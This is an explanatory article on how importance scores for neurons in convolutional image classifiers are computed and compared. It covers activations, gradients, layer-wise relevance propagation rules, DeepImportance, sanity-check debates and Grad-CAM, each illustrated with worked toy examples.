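# How important neurons in convolutional networks are identified and tested

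## What a neuron is and what it means for one to be important

A convolutional neural network takes in an image and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". It computes these scores through layers of simple arithmetic, and training adjusts the numbers in those layers over many labelled images until the scores come out right. Such a network can classify very well without its builders knowing how it does so. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) connects the demand for explanations to uses such as medical diagnosis and autonomous driving, where an opaque decision is a safety risk.

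Neuron importance analysis assigns each internal unit of a trained network an importance score, which measures how much the unit matters to the network's decisions, and then selects the units with the highest scores. "Matters" can mean several things, and a unit that ranks first under one meaning can rank last under another.

### From an image to a logit

A greyscale image enters the network as a grid of brightness values, say from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour image is three such grids. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters or kernels, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel underneath, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias.

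An image three pixels high and four wide has a black left half (pixel value 0) and a white right half (pixel value 1). A two-by-two filter with −1 down its left column and +1 down its right fits into six positions on this image, three across and two down. The weighted sum of the pixels is 2 where the filter straddles the boundary between black and white, and 0 everywhere else. Adding a bias of −0.5 turns these sums into 1.5 and −0.5. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then computes max(0, x), which replaces every negative number with zero, so two of the six outputs are 1.5 and four are 0. The filter therefore detects vertical edges with dark on the left and light on the right. Its grid of six outputs is called a channel, or feature map.

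A real layer has dozens or hundreds of filters, each with its own channel. The filters of the next layer usually take all of those channels as input, which lets them combine simple patterns into complicated ones. *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020), an interactive teaching tool, describes early layers as extracting features like edges and later layers as extracting things like car headlights. Pooling between convolutions shrinks the maps. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small block, and average pooling keeps the mean. A final layer computes a weighted sum of the remaining values for each class, giving a raw score called the logit. The class with the highest logit is the network's decision. Softmax then rescales the logits into positive numbers that sum to one.

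In some networks, the last steps are simple enough to work through by hand. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) studies networks that average each channel of the last convolutional layer over all its positions, multiply the average by a weight for the class, and add up the products to get the class's logit. The edge channel above averages 0.5, so if its weight for the class "door" is 4, it adds 2 to the door logit. The paper describes this weight as the channel's importance for the class, which is reasonable when the logit is just a weighted sum of the channel averages. Channels in earlier layers affect the logit through the layers that follow, so no single weight gives their importance.

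### One filter, many copies

The six outputs in the example come from applying the same weights at six places. Some papers count these as six neurons with shared weights, while others count the whole channel as one neuron. Wang and colleagues draw each channel as a single neuron. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) treats the positions as separate neurons, then adds up their scores for each filter. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) uses the word for a single weight. From here on, "neuron" means a whole channel, except where single positions are discussed.

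Scoring a whole channel requires reducing a grid to one number, and the score depends on the method used. The edge channel has a sum of 3, an average of 0.5 and a maximum of 1.5. Within one layer, sum and average rank the channels identically because all the maps are the same size. Across layers, their rankings can differ greatly. A 56 by 56 map has 64 times as many entries as a 7 by 7 map, so sums favour the large early maps.

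A channel can also push a logit up at one place in the image and down at another, and these contributions cancel in a plain sum. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) measured this in ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions tended to have large negative ones too, but this relationship weakened deeper in the network. A near-zero total for an early channel may therefore hide large contributions in both directions.

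### Activation, gradient and baseline

A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given image, which for the edge channel is 0.5 after averaging. Activation is the easiest quantity to read off, but it is a poor measure of importance. ReLU keeps activations at zero or above, but the weights that come after can be negative. If the edge channel's weight for "window" is −3, the same activation of 0.5 that adds 2 to the door logit subtracts 1.5 from the window logit. Dhamdhere and colleagues object to activation scores for this reason, and Melander and colleagues add that activation covers only what a neuron responds to, not its effect on everything downstream.

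The gradient is the rate at which a logit changes as the activation changes, with all else equal. For the edge channel's average activation, it is 4 for "door" and −3 for "window", so raising the average from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the door logit by 0.04. The door gradient for each of the six positions is only about 0.67, because each position makes up a sixth of the average.

Interpreting an activation of 0.5 also requires a baseline, which is a reference input or activation that stands for the absence of information. For image networks, Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest a black image. On an all-black image, the edge filter yields −0.5 everywhere, which ReLU changes to 0. The channel's baseline activation is therefore 0, and its contribution to "door" is 4 × (0.5 − 0) = 2. If the bias were +0.5, the channel would output 0.5 even on a black image, and only activation above that level would count.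 A black image is not always a good baseline, because a filter that detects dark regions is most active on it.

### Four questions under one word

A neuron's importance can mean how much the output changes when the neuron changes slightly, which the gradient measures, or what share of the output the neuron supplies. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. An extra dollar adds much more to the final sum in the second investment, so its slope is larger. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first supplies $105,000 of the final sum and the second only $10,000, so the first is more important by share even though the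 second is more important by slope.

The two quantities have different units. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that a slope is measured in units of output per unit of input, while a share is measured in units of output. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) still evaluates sensitivity methods and attribution methods as separate kinds.

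In a nonlinear network, the gradient with respect to an input can be zero even when that input accounts for the entire change in the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives a simple example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, although the input has raised the output by 1 from its value at the baseline input of 0.

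A neuron can contribute to a decision that would stay the same without it, because other neurons may compensate for its removal. Neither its contribution nor the effect of removing it shows how much the neuron responds to changes in the image. That response depends on the path from pixels to neuron, not on the path from neuron to logit.

A toy network with four neurons, A, B, C and D, illustrates all of this. Its cat logit is min(A + B, 4) + 3C + 6D. (Two ReLU layers can compute the cap as 4 − ReLU(4 − A − B).) For a certain photograph the activations are 6, 4, 0.5 and 0.1, which gives a cat logit of 4 + 1.5 + 0.6 = 6.1. The dog logit does not depend on these neurons and is 5.0, so the decision is "cat". The baseline is zero for every neuron. Darkening the photograph a little changes the activations to 5.8, 2.5, 0.45 and 0.1.

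| Neuron | Activation | Slope of the cat logit | Share of the cat logit | Fall in the cat logit without it | Reaction to the darker image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 (decision becomes "dog") | 0.05 |
| D | 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The shares come from raising all four activations from zero together, each at its own constant rate. A and B reach the cap when they are 40% of the way up, at 2.4 and 1.6, and add nothing after that.

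Each neuron ranks as the most important in at least one column. D has the steepest slope and A the largest share, but removing either one leaves the decision unchanged. Only removing C changes it from cat to dog. B reacts thirty times as much as C to the darker image, yet the cat logit falls by just 0.15, all of it through C, because A and B together are still well above the cap. A neuron can be useful even if the decision survives without it. For example, removing A and B together lowers the cat logit to 2.1.

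Trained networks show the same kind of disagreement. In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) argue that channel scores conflate a channel's relevance to the task with whether other channels in its layer could replace it. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For each channel, they estimated how much of the variation in its input it captures, one of their two measures related to replaceability, and how closely its average activation follows the margin by which the correct class wins. Within layers, training reduced the rank correlation between these two estimates from about 0.7 to an average of 0.012. This casts doubt on a single all-purpose importance score, but the estimates are statistical proxies, and a low correlation between them does not by itself show what happens when someone removes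 a channel.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, compared how strongly neurons react to altered images with how much they contribute to a class's score. They altered the images with adversarial perturbations, which mislead the network but are too slight for a person to notice, and recorded the average change in each neuron's output. They then ranked the neurons of the next-to-last layer by that change and, separately, by activation times weight for the class the attack targeted. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, the rank correlation averaged 0.428, with individual classes between 0.36 and 0.53. This is evidence of a connection, as Zhang and colleagues conclude, but the correlation is weak enough that one ranking is a poor substitute for the other.

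Their name for the reaction, "neuron sensitivity", can be confusing because many authors use "sensitivity" for the gradient. *One Neuron to Fool Them All* (2020) uses "neuron sensitivity" for the smallest change to a neuron's output that makes the network misclassify the image, so a large value means the neuron is insensitive. In the toy network, the value for C is about 0.37, because lowering C's output by that much makes the cat and dog logits equal.

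### One image, one class or a whole dataset

All the scores in the table belong to one photograph. Wan and colleagues class explanations of a single image as local, those of a category or concept as semi-local, and those of the model as a whole as global. (Ancona and colleagues use "local" and "global" for slope and share, which has nothing to do with the number of images.)

Combining local scores into a class or dataset score requires a rule, and the choice of rule can determine the result. If a neuron adds 2 to a logit on half the images and subtracts 2 on the other half, its average is 0, but the average of its absolute values is 2. Zhang and colleagues use voting instead of averaging. For each image, the top neuron gets 20 points, the next gets 19, and so on down to 1. DeepImportance, the method in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020),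 accumulates scores over the training set.

Class-level scores support statements that no single image can, such as "wheels are features of all cars", an example from Dhamdhere and colleagues. Some neurons matter across many classes. In the ImageNet network that Dhamdhere and colleagues studied, one filter highlighted glare in photographs with different labels. A dataset-wide score suits such a neuron but can understate the importance of one that matters for only a single class. A neuron that adds 5 to the right logit for one class in a thousand, and nothing elsewhere, averages 0.005 over a balanced dataset, though the network may be unable to recognise that class without it.

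### What people want the scores for

Someone who wants to explain a particular diagnosis needs to know each neuron's share of the network's output for that image. Software testers want to know which neurons a set of test images should exercise, and DeepImportance was designed to identify them.

Pruning removes parts of a network to make it smaller and faster, and it succeeds only if the network still performs well without them. Pruning scores often measure this only indirectly. *Structured Channel Network Pruning with Bi-Sparse Matrix Factorization* (2026), for example, splits each layer's weight matrix into two factors and scores a channel by the length of its row in one of them. It then rescales the scores layer by layer, because raw values from different layers may not be comparable.

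Repairing a network starts with its faulty neurons. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to reduce how much their most sensitive neurons responded to adversarial perturbations. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, these networks withstood attacks better than networks trained with the leading adversarial training methods of the time.

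## Scoring neurons by passing the decision backwards through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, calculates how much neurons in any layer contribute to the logit. It divides the logit among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's portion among the neurons below that, and so on down to the pixels. The portion a neuron receives is its relevance. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method to find which pixels count as evidence for or against a class, but the backward pass also scores every neuron along the way.

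### Dividing the relevance of one neuron

Suppose three neurons E, F and G have activations 2, 1 and 3 and feed a single output neuron through weights 1, 2 and −1. Each contributes its activation times its weight, so the contributions are 2, 2 and −3, and the output is their sum, 1. LRP assigns each neuron a fraction of the output's relevance equal to its fraction of this sum. E gets 2/1 × 1 = 2, F also gets 2, and G gets −3, so G counts against the decision even though it is the most active of the three.

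In a real network a neuron feeds many neurons in the layer above, and its relevance is the sum of what it gets from each of them:

Rᵢ = Σₖ [ aᵢwᵢₖ / (zₖ + ε·sign(zₖ)) ] × Rₖ

Here aᵢ is the neuron's activation, wᵢₖ is its weight into neuron k in the layer above, Rₖ is the relevance of k, and zₖ is the total input to k, including k's bias. The small positive number ε keeps the denominator away from zero.

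If there is no bias and ε is zero, the fractions for each upper neuron add up to one, so a layer passes on as much relevance as it received. This property, called conservation, means that the relevances in every layer add up to the logit. In the example, 2 + 2 − 3 = 1.

Conservation alone guarantees very little. In *Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition*, Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2017) point out that giving every pixel an equal share of the logit would satisfy conservation, and so would giving the whole logit to the first pixel. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints, which many different formulas can meet. The formula above is plausible because it divides relevance in the same proportions in which the activations flowed forward. Montavon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original method, nevertheless called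 its rules mainly heuristic. They derived their own rules by approximating each neuron's relevance with a linear function around a point where that relevance is zero.

### Sums close to zero

The formula becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If G's activation rises to 3.9, the three contributions add up to only 0.1. Suppose the next weight is 10, so that the output neuron's relevance is still 1. Then E and F each receive a relevance of 20, and G receives −39. Setting ε to 0.1 halves these scores, so the stabiliser absorbs half of the output neuron's relevance. A very large ε absorbs nearly all of it.

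Bach and colleagues also proposed a rule that avoids the problem by dividing positive and negative contributions separately. In the notation that later papers use, neurons with positive contributions share α times the relevance, neurons with negative contributions share −β times the relevance, and α − β = 1. For the original activations of 2, 1 and 3, the rules give:

| Rule | E | F | G | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
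| Basic rule, ε = 0 | 2 | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| Stabilised, ε = 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

With α = 1 and β = 0, negative contributions drop out, so G gets zero relevance, the same as a neuron that does nothing. Montavon and colleagues' deep Taylor decomposition leads to the same positive-only rule for layers that follow a ReLU. The rule in the 2015 paper has a plus sign and α + β = 1. One setting mentioned there, α = β = 0.5, gives G a relevance of 0.5 and E and F 0.25 each, which moves G from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

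Many users mix rules within one network. For instance, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies the stabilised rule with ε = 1 to the fully connected layer and the α-β rule to the convolutional layers.

### Convolution, pooling and bias

A convolution computes a weighted sum at every position, so the same formula applies, with each position treated as a separate neuron. A position receives relevance from all the positions and filters above that took it as input. Adding up the relevance of all positions in a channel gives the relevance of the channel.

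Under the basic rule, an input of zero always has zero relevance. When the edge filter described earlier straddles the boundary, two white pixels contribute 1 each, two black pixels contribute 0, and the bias of −0.5 brings the output to 1.5. If this position has a relevance of 1.5, the white pixels get 1 each, the bias gets −0.5, and the black pixels get nothing, although there would be no edge without them. In one set of experiments on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, Bach and colleagues scaled the pixels to run from −1 to 1 so that both ink and blank paper could serve as evidence. The blank gap at the top of a 4 then received strong positive relevance for "4" and negative relevance for "9".

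ReLU doesn't change relevance, so all the relevance that reaches a neuron's output passes to its inputs. Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal weights, so activations of 1 and 3 in a block receive a quarter and three quarters of the relevance. Max pooling gives all the relevance to the larger activation, 3.

Bias is harder to handle because it has no input to pass its share of the relevance to. One can leave that share unassigned or spread it over the neuron's inputs. The four-neuron toy network from the previous section shows how much this choice can matter. Its cat logit is 4 − ReLU(4 − A − B) + 3C + 6D, and the ReLU outputs zero for the example photograph. The basic rule therefore gives A and B no relevance, as multiplying activation by gradient would, even though removing both would lower the logit by 4. C gets 1.5, D gets 0.6, and the constant keeps the remaining 4 of the logit's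 6.1.

### The DeepImportance ranking

DeepImportance turns these scores for single images into a ranking of neurons. The algorithm of Gerasimou and colleagues takes a trained network, a set of images and a number m, and goes through these steps:

1. For each image, a forward pass computes all activations and the logit of the class in question, before softmax.
2. A backward pass redistributes that logit layer by layer with LRP and stores the relevance of every neuron. The relevance that would go to a bias is spread over the inputs of its layer.
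3. After the last image, the algorithm combines the stored relevances into one score per neuron. Gerasimou and colleagues mention normalised relevance as an option but use cumulative relevance, the plain sum over images.
4. It returns the m neurons with the highest scores.

As written, the algorithm ranks the neurons of all layers together. This would favour narrow layers, because conservation makes each layer divide the same logit among its neurons, so a neuron in a layer of 12 channels gets a larger share on average than one in a layer of 128. In their experiments, Gerasimou and colleagues instead select neurons within one layer, usually the penultimate, because they argue that it holds the high-level features that matter for meaning.

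That choice also greatly simplifies the calculation. In LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, two small digit classifiers in the study, the penultimate layer is fully connected, and relevance reaches it from the output in one step. Apart from the bias and the stabiliser, a neuron's relevance in that layer is its activation times its weight for the class. Relevance does not have to pass through a convolution, and most of the differences between propagation rules in deep networks do not affect the scores. They would when ranking the channels of an early layer.

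Gerasimou and colleagues set m to 6, 8, 10 or 12, partly because their coverage measure counts combinations of neuron behaviour, and the number of combinations grows quickly with m. Six neurons are half of the 12 feature maps in LeNet-1's relevant layer but only 5% of the 120 neurons in LeNet-4's, so "important" is a much stricter label in LeNet-4. The researchers leave a principled way of choosing m to future work.

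Like Dhamdhere and colleagues, Gerasimou and colleagues reject raw activation as a measure of a neuron's importance because an active neuron may support the wrong class. Their plots of activation and relevance for the same neurons in the penultimate layer of a LeNet differ visibly.

Proponents of relevance scores argue that sensitivity analysis shows what would make a picture of a dog more or less dog-like to the network, whereas relevance shows what made the network call it a dog. Relevance is therefore the natural choice for a tester who wants to know which neurons contributed most to past decisions, but it may not find better neurons in practice. When Gerasimou and colleagues tested how strongly their selected neurons react to altered pixels, they compared them only with random neurons, so a ranking by activation or gradient might have done as well.

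### Adding up relevance over many images

Summing scores over images can change the ranking more than the propagation rule does. Suppose the edge channel from earlier adds 2 to the correct logit on each picture of a door and subtracts 1.5 on each picture of a window, while a second channel adds 0.3 to the correct logit on every picture. Over 100 doors and 100 windows, the edge channel totals 200 − 150 = 50 and the second channel totals 200 × 0.3 = 60, so the second channel ranks higher.

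Even in the same network, the scores depend on the mix of photographs, because the neurons for a class get more weight when that class has more images. With 150 doors and 50 windows, the edge channel scores 225 and the second channel still scores 60. With 50 doors and 150 windows, the edge channel falls to −125. Adding up the scores within each class first and then weighting the classes equally would fix this, but the contributions from doors and windows would still cancel.

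Adding up absolute values would stop the cancellation, but a neuron that opposes the right decision on every image would then rank as high as one that supports it. The better choice depends on the purpose. Someone looking for faulty neurons may well want both kinds on the list.

Regression networks are particularly hard to score this way. Gerasimou and colleagues also apply DeepImportance to Dave-2, a network that predicts a steering angle. If a network's output is positive for right turns and negative for left turns, a neuron that supplies most of the signal for left turns gets a large negative score and falls to the bottom of the importance ranking.

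The scores are also biased towards confident decisions. Since an image's relevances add up to its logit, an image with a logit of 20 has twice the total relevance of one with a logit of 10. Dividing each image's relevances by their total would give every image the same total relevance.

Aggregated relevance has nevertheless proved useful for pruning networks. *Sparse Explanations of Neural Networks Using Pruned Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Yanez Sarmiento, Witzke and colleagues, 2024) describes how two groups in 2021 used relevance summed over many inputs to remove a large part of the parameters, while predictive performance held steady or improved. This is good evidence that low cumulative relevance marks neurons a network can spare. It is weaker evidence about the order of the highest-scoring neurons, which DeepImportance uses.

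### When the later layers stop mattering

A relevance score should depend on the decision it is meant to explain. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found that many propagation rules produce scores that hardly depend on the decision, at least by the time relevance reaches the pixels.

Repeated averaging makes the relevance scores of lower neurons depend less on the decision. Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second passes 40% and 60%. If a decision puts all relevance on the first neuron at the top, the split is 70/30 one layer down, 61/39 after two layers and about 58/42 after three. If the opposite decision puts it all on the second neuron, the splits are 40/60, 52/48 and about 56/44. The gap between the two decisions shrinks from 100 percentage points to 30, then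 9, then 2.7. After a few more layers, both decisions would give the lower neurons almost the same scores.

Sixt and colleagues proved the general version. The positive-only rule multiplies the relevances by a matrix of non-negative numbers at each layer. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers can then change only the scale of the relevances, which most visualisations normalise away. Overlapping convolutions slow this convergence compared with fully connected layers, but do not prevent it.

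They then measured the effect on VGG-16 (a 16-layer image classifier), ResNet-50 and a six-layer network for CIFAR-10, using 200 validation images. In one test they explained a random class instead of the true one. In another they randomised the weights of VGG-16 and ResNet-50, starting from the last layer. They compared the pixel maps by structural similarity, a measure that equals 1 for identical images. The affected rules scored close to 1 when the class changed, while other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The positive-only rule produced practically the same map when it explained a photograph as a Persian cat and as a King Charles spaniel.

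In a third test, which did not use the class scores, Sixt and colleagues fed two random relevance vectors into the final layer, propagated both backwards and measured how closely their directions agreed. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified rules. With the positive-only rule, the median came within a millionth of 1 even in the six-layer network.

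The α-β rule converged at its common setting of α = 2 and β = 1. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less strongly on VGG-16, but the maps became noisy. The basic rule did not converge, and neither did DeepLIFT, a related method that propagates differences from a reference input. In DeepLIFT, positive and negative relevance can influence each other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT also converged, which strongly supports their explanation.

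Mixing rules only partly helps. With the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the α-β rule in the convolutional layers, VGG-16's maps did change when its later layers changed. But mostly some regions became stronger and others weaker, while the fine structure stayed the same. The mixture did not solve the problem on ResNet-50, which has a single fully connected layer.

How much this problem affects a ranking of neurons depends on the layer. It does not affect the DeepImportance experiments on LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, because they rank neurons in the penultimate layer, where there is no chain of matrices to converge. It would affect a ranking of early channels by the positive-only rule, which would give nearly the same order for every class.

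### The developers' replies

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) defended relevance propagation in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Five of the six had co-written the original 2015 paper on the method. They criticise the practice of randomising a network's later layers and ranking methods by how much their maps change.

One of their objections is that noise does well in such a test. They prove that uncorrelated maps have about the lowest possible structural similarity. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look much like noise, so gradient methods may pass just because their maps are noisy.

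Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should not change completely when upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers' output does not depend on a pixel, no upper layer's output can depend on it either, whether that layer is random or trained, so the pixel's relevance should stay near zero. Strongly active channels also tend to dominate the neurons above them. Suppose two equally large groups of channels feed into a neuron through random weights, and one group is at least ten times as active as the other. By the paper's theorem, the probability that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3%. Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, add to the effect. When they randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the logits before and after were still clearly correlated, so similar explanations were appropriate.

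Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by blurring the image regions that each one scored highest, using three ImageNet networks and 1,000 images. Several LRP variants did better than gradient methods, because blurring the regions they picked lowered the prediction much more. Binder and colleagues concede that this test is imperfect too, because it produces unnatural images. They agree that changing a network's parameters should change its explanations, but they think randomising the parameters can only show whether there is any effect, and cannot rank the methods that pass.

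The point about noise is convincing and weakens any ranking of methods based on randomisation. It does not explain why an intact network should yield the same map for a cat and a dog. The argument about active channels also has a drawback for ranking neurons. If the most active channels get the largest relevances with almost any upper layers, ranking neurons by the size of their relevance is close to ranking them by activation, which Gerasimou and colleagues had rejected. Keeping the sign of the relevances reduces this problem, as Binder and colleagues note for the randomisation test itself.

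Another reply comes from a 2022 benchmark of explanations with known correct answers, which Samek, one of LRP's inventors, co-wrote. According to Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues, the benchmark did not confirm the insensitivity, and LRP was among the best methods tested. Samek and his co-authors suggest that convergence may matter only in the limit of very many layers. The measurements on the six-layer network are evidence against this for the positive-only rule, but not for rules that keep negative relevance.

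*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that maps from modified backward rules barely react to randomised weights, but notes that these rules have helped to detect spurious correlations. It explains this by arguing that the maps show which input information a decision used, not how much each input mattered. If that is right, ranking anything by them is a mistake. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution to choices that papers leave unstated, including modified backward rules. For a neuron ranking, the choices to report would include the rule, the treatment of bias, the layer and how scores are added up across images.

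### Separating and thinning out relevance

Contrastive LRP, one of several variants that try to make relevance sharper, computes one map for the chosen class and another for all other classes, then subtracts the second from the first. The result depends more on the class, but Sixt and colleagues found that the underlying convergence remains. Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues also cite 2021 work on the "erasing object" problem: relevance that both maps share cancels out, so a feature that matters can vanish. For example, a neuron that adds 5 to both the cat and the dog logit would look irrelevant to "cat".

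Cancellation can also happen inside a single backward pass. In *Relative Attributing Propagation*, Nam, Gur and colleagues (2020) describe a highly active neuron that excites one neuron above it and inhibits another. Under the α-β rule, its positive and negative relevance nearly cancel, although it strongly influences both neurons. Their method, RAP, scores neurons by the size of their influence, regardless of direction. It then subtracts the same amount from the score of every active neuron in a layer, so that the total stays the same and neurons with little influence get negative scores.

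A negative score therefore marks a lack of influence in RAP, whereas in LRP it marks evidence against the decision. RAP's first step gives E, F and G scores of 0.29, 0.29 and 0.43, so G, which had the lowest relevance under the basic rule, now has the highest. This ranking is useful for finding the most influential neurons, but it would badly mislead someone who wants to know which neurons supported the decision.

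Nam and colleagues tested RAP mainly by measuring how well the pixels it marks as relevant match the object in the picture. On ImageNet images with outlined objects, the average overlap between the relevant region and the object was 62%, against 56% for positive-only LRP. This is a doubtful measure of faithfulness, because a network may rely on the background. Bach and colleagues had seen signs of this in an older type of classifier, for which blue sky seemed to count as evidence of an aeroplane. A map that correctly showed the sky would score lower on this measure. A more relevant test set up to 4,000 of the lowest-scoring pixels to zero. The accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 hardly changed when RAP chose the pixels, but fell quickly when the other methods that produce negative scores chose them. RAP therefore seems to identify pixels the network does not need.

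Pruned relevance propagation, which Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues published in 2024 and revised in October 2025, removes small relevances at each layer before passing the rest on. The user sets a proportion p of the relevance to remove, separately for positive and negative values. If four neurons have relevances of 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5 and p is 0.2, the method removes the two smallest, because together they make up 20% of the total. One variant scales the remaining two up to 6.25 and 3.75, which restores the sum of 10. The other sets the activations of the removed neurons to zero and applies the LRP formula again. This changes the denominators, so it can flip the sign of a remaining neuron's relevance.

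On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both variants concentrated relevance on fewer pixels and placed more of it on the outlined object. Most of the gain came with p below 0.2, and at high values the method began to remove relevance from the object. Faithfulness, measured by how fast the class score drops when the most relevant pixels are removed first, was slightly worse than for ordinary LRP in most settings, mainly because of pixels low in the ranking.

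Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues suggest that the method could help to study what deeper layers have learned, because it also makes the relevance of internal neurons sparser. In a cumulative ranking, the method would penalise neurons that contribute a little to everything. The channel that adds 0.3 on every picture might fall below the threshold each time and end with a score of zero, even though it ranked above the edge channel when doors and windows were equally common.

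## Scoring neurons with gradients

Relevance propagation requires a rule for every kind of layer, whereas gradients can be computed with the backpropagation already used in training. Starting backpropagation from a logit gives the slope of that logit with respect to every neuron in the network. The simplest gradient score is this slope, and most of the others were designed to fix a fault in an earlier one.

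### The average slope of a channel

For a channel, the slope is a grid of numbers, one for each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the grid:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂F/∂Aₖᵢⱼ

Here F is the logit, Aₖᵢⱼ is the activation of channel k at row i and column j, and Z is the number of positions. Grad-CAM uses these averages to weight the maps of the last convolutional layer, then sums the weighted maps into a heat map of the evidence for a class. This amounts to treating the rest of the network as linear.

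In the networks of Zhou and colleagues, the rest of the network really is linear, so αₖ equals the class weight up to a constant factor. For the edge channel and "door", αₖ is the weight of 4 divided by the six positions, or about 0.67. The factor of six is the same for every channel in the layer, so it doesn't change the ranking.

In *Choose Your Neuron*, Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2018) use αₖ itself as a measure of neuron importance. They computed it for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 on 10,000 animal photographs. The channel rankings for two images had an average rank correlation of 0.817 when the images were of the same class and 0.076 when they were of different classes. They suggest that this is partly because a ReLU network is linear within regions of its input space, and images of the same class share a region more often. Every gradient for a class also depends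 on that class's output weights, which would make the rankings similar even if the images didn't share a region. In the networks of Zhou and colleagues, the ranking for a class would be exactly the same for every image.

A score this stable is useful for describing what a class depends on, but it reveals little about an individual photograph, because a neuron that outputs zero can still have a steep slope. In the toy network, neuron D had the steepest slope but the smallest share of the cat logit.

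### Multiplying by the activation

Gradient times activation, a × ∂F/∂a, gives inactive neurons a score of zero. It estimates how far the class logit F would fall if the activation a went to zero, assuming the slope stays constant. The sign shows whether the neuron's activation raises or lowers the logit.

A channel's score is usually the sum of activation times gradient over its positions. Averaging the gradients before multiplying can give a different score. If a channel has activations of 3 and 0 at two positions, with gradients of 1 and −1, the products add up to 3. But the average gradient is 0, so multiplying it by the total activation gives 0.

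Gradient times activation assumes a constant slope, and this assumption often fails. Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate this with networks small enough to check by hand, including one in which a hidden neuron y = x feeds an output of max(y − 1, 0). For an input of 1 + δ, with δ small and positive, the output is δ and the slope is 1, so the neuron's score is 1 + δ. With δ = 0.1, the neuron gets a score of 1.1 for an output of 0.1. (The paper prints the input as 1 − δ, but then the slope and the score are both zero.) The score also jumps from 0 to 1 as the input passes 1, while the output barely changes. Melander and colleagues likewise describe gradient times activation as prone to noisy fluctuations.

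Saturation causes the opposite error. Let y = 2x and let the output be min(y, 1). (The paper prints max, which would not be flat here.) At x = 1, y is 2, and the output has stayed at 1 since y reached 1. The slope is 0, so the score is 0, even though y alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

### When relevance propagation gives the same scores

In many ReLU networks, the basic rule of relevance propagation is gradient times activation in another form. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, show why. Suppose neuron i feeds neuron j, which feeds the logit k, and the relevance of k is its own value. The basic rule gives j a relevance of aⱼwⱼₖ. Neuron i then receives a fraction aᵢwᵢⱼ/aⱼ of this, because the total input to an active ReLU neuron equals its activation. The aⱼ cancels:

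(aᵢwᵢⱼ / aⱼ) × aⱼwⱼₖ = aᵢ × wᵢⱼwⱼₖ

The product of the two weights is the slope of the logit along this route. Inactive neurons pass on neither relevance nor gradient, so adding up all routes through active neurons gives aᵢ times the gradient. The same cancellation happens at every further layer.

The near-cancelling example from the previous section illustrates this. Neuron E had an activation of 2, a weight of 1 into the next neuron and a weight of 10 after that. Its relevance of 20, which came from dividing by a sum of 0.1, equals 2 × 1 × 10. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) favours computing the product directly because this leaves no denominator to stabilise.

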